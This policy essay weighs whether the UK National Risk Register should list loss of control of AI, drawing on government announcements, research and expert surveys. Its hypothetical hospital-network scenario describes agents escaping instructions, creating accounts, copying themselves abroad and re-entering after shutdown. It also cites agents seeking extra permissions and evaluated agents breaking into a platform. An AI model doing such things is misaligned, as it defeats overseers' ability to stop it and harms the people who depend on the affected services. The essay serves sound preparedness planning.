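The Cabinet Office did not grant the first request in the register published in July, judging by the additions it announced. For the first few days, a hospital that loses its software needs the same backup whatever the cause, so officials could argue that digital resilience failure covers the consequences. After that, the cause matters. A supplier works to restore the service after an accident like the one in July 2024, but a supplier acting under a foreign government's order might not restore it at all. Organisations would then need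 a replacement, which takes far longer to arrange than a backup.

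## Whether loss of control of AI should have its own entry

According to Parallel Parliament, Iqbal Mohamed, the Independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. This was two months before the four MPs wrote their letter. Dan Jarvis answered for the Cabinet Office five days later but did not say whether it would. He wrote that officials kept all risks under review and that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

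The public knows very little about that second register. According to Jarvis's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", across national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say how many scenarios it contains, how officials score them, or whether anyone outside central government can read them. Officials have therefore done some of the work an entry would need, but outsiders can't judge how well. It is also unclear who keeps the AI risk register now. Ministers announced new AI measures in October through the Cabinet Office and did not name DSIT among the bodies involved.

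The July 2026 edition does not appear to have taken up Mohamed's suggestion, since none of the additions described in the official guide concerns loss of control. In a progress report published the same day, the Cabinet Office put AI under "longer term challenges" and discussed jobs, deepfakes and falling trust in institutions, but not AI systems escaping human oversight.

### The announcements of October and November 2026

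Ministers were much more direct three months later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Officials warned that a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, "could play out quicker and wider than other major incidents".

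That day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that officials were drawing up plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). They were working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses. For example, a hospital might report that staff had stopped an agent that was trying to give itself extra permissions. Such reports would help anyone scoring the risk by recording how often things nearly go wrong.

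Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. There was little to judge on loss of control, because ministers were still "developing" plans and "considering" amendments. Their firmest commitment was to extend a cyber defence programme that had used AI to help find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree to. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

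The government also promised an amendment to the Bill that commits ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. This is not the amendment Narayan had suggested. The Bill already requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, though a near miss with a company's own AI agent might not count as an attack. The government could next say more in the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December.

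### The argument in four premises

The case for an entry depends on four claims:

1. Some losses of control would be discrete events that need an emergency response.
2. Officials could write a usable worst-case scenario for one.
3. The scenario would meet the register's thresholds.
4. A public entry would improve preparation, beyond what generic planning and the internal AI risk register already achieve.

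Anyone who rejects the first claim should be satisfied with the "chronic risk" label. It is also possible to accept the first three claims and still think a separate entry would be a waste of effort.

### Premise 1: a discrete emergency

In the October announcements, officials more or less conceded that loss of control could be a sudden event, since they don't write incident response plans for slow trends. An incident in July 2026 also supports this view, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

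People could also lose control gradually. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a risk in which people hand over key decisions to AI and become less able to shape their own lives. That would be a chronic risk in the ordinary sense, with no single emergency to plan for. If people are more likely to lose control this way, the government has put AI in the right category.

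But the possibility of a slow loss of control is no reason to leave out a fast one. The government treats climate change as a chronic risk and still scores floods and heatwaves, and it could divide AI risks in the same way. Some cases would be mixed, such as an AI system that gained access to computers over several months and then used it all at once. Human attackers do this too, and officials still score the resulting damage as an event. The first premise therefore seems sound.

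### Premise 2: a usable scenario

Writing the scenario is harder, partly because experts disagree on what loss of control means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews the definitions. Some require an AI system more intelligent than humans, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" one. They also differ on whether control can be regained. In the International AI Safety Report, control is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't imply that the loss is permanent.

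The Apollo researchers then took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, and sorted the results into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to reach the economic threshold for a national-level event in the United States' own risk assessment.
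- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The researchers warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact, but the middle degree, a bounded incident, suits the register well because it would do national damage while leaving responders able to act. Deviation is too minor for a national list. Strict loss of control would leave nobody to carry out the plan, and officials would probably exclude it anyway as a highly unlikely extreme.

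In a hypothetical example, a company that runs computer networks for hospitals and councils uses AI agents to maintain them. The agents begin to act outside their instructions, create new accounts and copy themselves to rented servers abroad. Staff cut off the agents' access, but the copies get back in through the new accounts. Hospitals disconnect their systems for two weeks while engineers search for what is left, and thousands of operations are postponed. Officials could estimate the deaths, cost and duration much as they do for a cyber attack.

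A sceptic could reply that this is guesswork, since nobody knows how the next systems will behave. Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser at the AI Security Institute, gives this view some support in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, where he says that tests have shown AI models bypassing safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security expect breakthroughs to come from a mix of techniques and specialised models, not from scale alone, and want the UK to prepare for several AI futures (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). A scenario about current agents could mislead planners about later systems, as the influenza scenario did about Covid-19.

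The government already deals with this problem for pandemics by preparing for "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Planners assume how many people fall ill and work from there. For AI, they could assume the number of organisations affected and the time needed to regain control, without specifying the type of system. *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced by the government's science office (GO-Science) with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, gives departments a set of scenarios as a "shared baseline". These describe broad futures rather than emergencies, but a risk owner could check whether a draft emergency scenario makes sense in each of them.

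Officials would still have to decide whether loss of control is an accident or an attack, because they assess the two differently. Stix and colleagues allow for both pure malfunctions and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A malfunction looks like an accident, which would be scored over five years. An agent that works around the people trying to stop it looks more like an attacker, but assessors would struggle to rate its "intent" as they do a terrorist group's. The five-year window seems more suitable, since no hostile person need be involved, but AI may change too fast for a forecast that long.

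### Premise 3: the thresholds

The UK Government requires each risk on the register to have "a substantial impact on the UK's safety, security and/or critical systems". The scenario must be plausible, but there is no minimum likelihood. The required impact is not very high, since 41 deaths could give an AI incident the same impact score as the three new cyber attacks.

Likelihood is much less certain. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate it, though they think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat at some point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest relevant set of estimates, from a survey of 272 experts. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective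 safeguards, five types stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

One of the 24 risks is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, so its probability must also be above 5%. These numbers measure something different from the register's scores, so they can't be converted directly. If they could, the risk would score at least 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same position as a pandemic.

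| | Expert survey | National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | anywhere in the world | mainly in the UK |
| Deaths in the top category | more than 1 million | more than 1,000 |
| Economic loss in the top category | more than $100 billion | tens of billions of pounds |
| What the probability covers | every catastrophe of one type | one scenario |
| Period | five years | five years, or two for attacks |

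A global catastrophe can score highly on the register even though the UK has a little under 1% of the world's people. If one killed a million people, spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 of them would be in Britain, well inside the register's top band. The UK's score could be low, however, if all the deaths were in other countries.

A bigger problem is that the survey's categories are so broad. "Catastrophic" also covers intangible harm, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, which needn't involve any emergency. The experts probably also counted the same disasters under several categories. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, and it is hard to believe that most of the experts think catastrophe is that likely. The published figures are also averages, which a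 few very high answers can pull upwards.

However, the survey may leave out most of the events that would interest a British planner. An accident that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the register's highest impact score but fall far below the survey's threshold for deaths, and smaller incidents are usually more common than enormous ones.

So the survey can't supply a score, but it does make a negligible one hard to defend. Even if the chance of a bounded incident in the UK were only a twentieth of the survey's 5%, it would be 0.25% over five years, enough for a likelihood score of 2. In a letter published on 30 November, the government's AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also said there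 was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Officials could publish a score with a wide uncertainty range, as they seem to have done for digital resilience failure.

### Premise 4: better preparation

The last premise is the most doubtful. Generic plans should already cover much of what an AI incident would require, such as paper records and extra staff for a hospital that has lost its computers. The UK Government also keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency.

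An entry also does not guarantee a good plan. Severe space weather, in which eruptions from the sun disrupt satellites and power grids, has been on the register for years, but the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government had "an incomplete understanding" of how different sectors would respond. The centre did not know whether sectors would use generic plans or plans specific to the risk, and departments had run few exercises to test the plans.

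Generic plans don't cover stopping the AI, though. In the hospital example, someone has to find every copy of the agents, persuade companies abroad to switch off servers, and decide whether to disconnect hospitals that are still working normally. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but "very little" about what to do afterwards. He proposes a framework that begins with containing the system and neutralising the threat. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, also argues for emergency response protocols. The Cabinet Office accepted in October that the task would need "new expertise and capabilities".

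The government may also need new legal powers. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, and that current safeguards depend heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. An entry in the register would not create those powers. Ministers could legislate, train specialists and run exercises without publishing any scenario, and they have begun some of this work.

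A public entry would have more modest benefits. It would reach hospitals, councils and businesses that presumably can't consult the internal AI risk register. Entries also describe the capabilities needed for response and recovery, according to the Cabinet Office, so officials would have to say publicly what containing an AI system requires. The entry would also need a risk owner. Several bodies currently share the planning for AI incidents, and it isn't obvious which of them would take charge when one began.

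MPs and auditors could then check the plans against a published scenario. This matters because outside experts have doubted the country's readiness for some time. In a joint paper, the Turing centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described the UK as "inadequately resilient to the risks posed by AI" (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). The Institute for Government, a think tank, has argued that "resilience and readiness" must be part of the response to AI alongside regulation, beginning with resilience against misinformation. It returned to the subject in December 2026 with *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. These arguments are for preparing in general, so ministers could act on them without changing the register.

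Officials have sometimes listed risks separately even when they share consequences. The 2026 edition has separate entries for the failure of water infrastructure and for a cyber attack on it, although people lose their water in both. The cyber attack entry is useful because engineers fighting an intruder need different help from engineers mending a burst main. Similarly, engineers dealing with an AI agent that resists shutdown would need different help from engineers fixing a faulty software update.

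Officials could start by linking a loss-of-control scenario to the entry on digital resilience failure, which would take less work than writing a full entry. They could reuse that entry's account of the disruption, then add the steps for containing an AI system and name whoever is responsible for them. If exercises showed that the response had little in common with recovery from an ordinary outage, the next edition could give loss of control its own entry.
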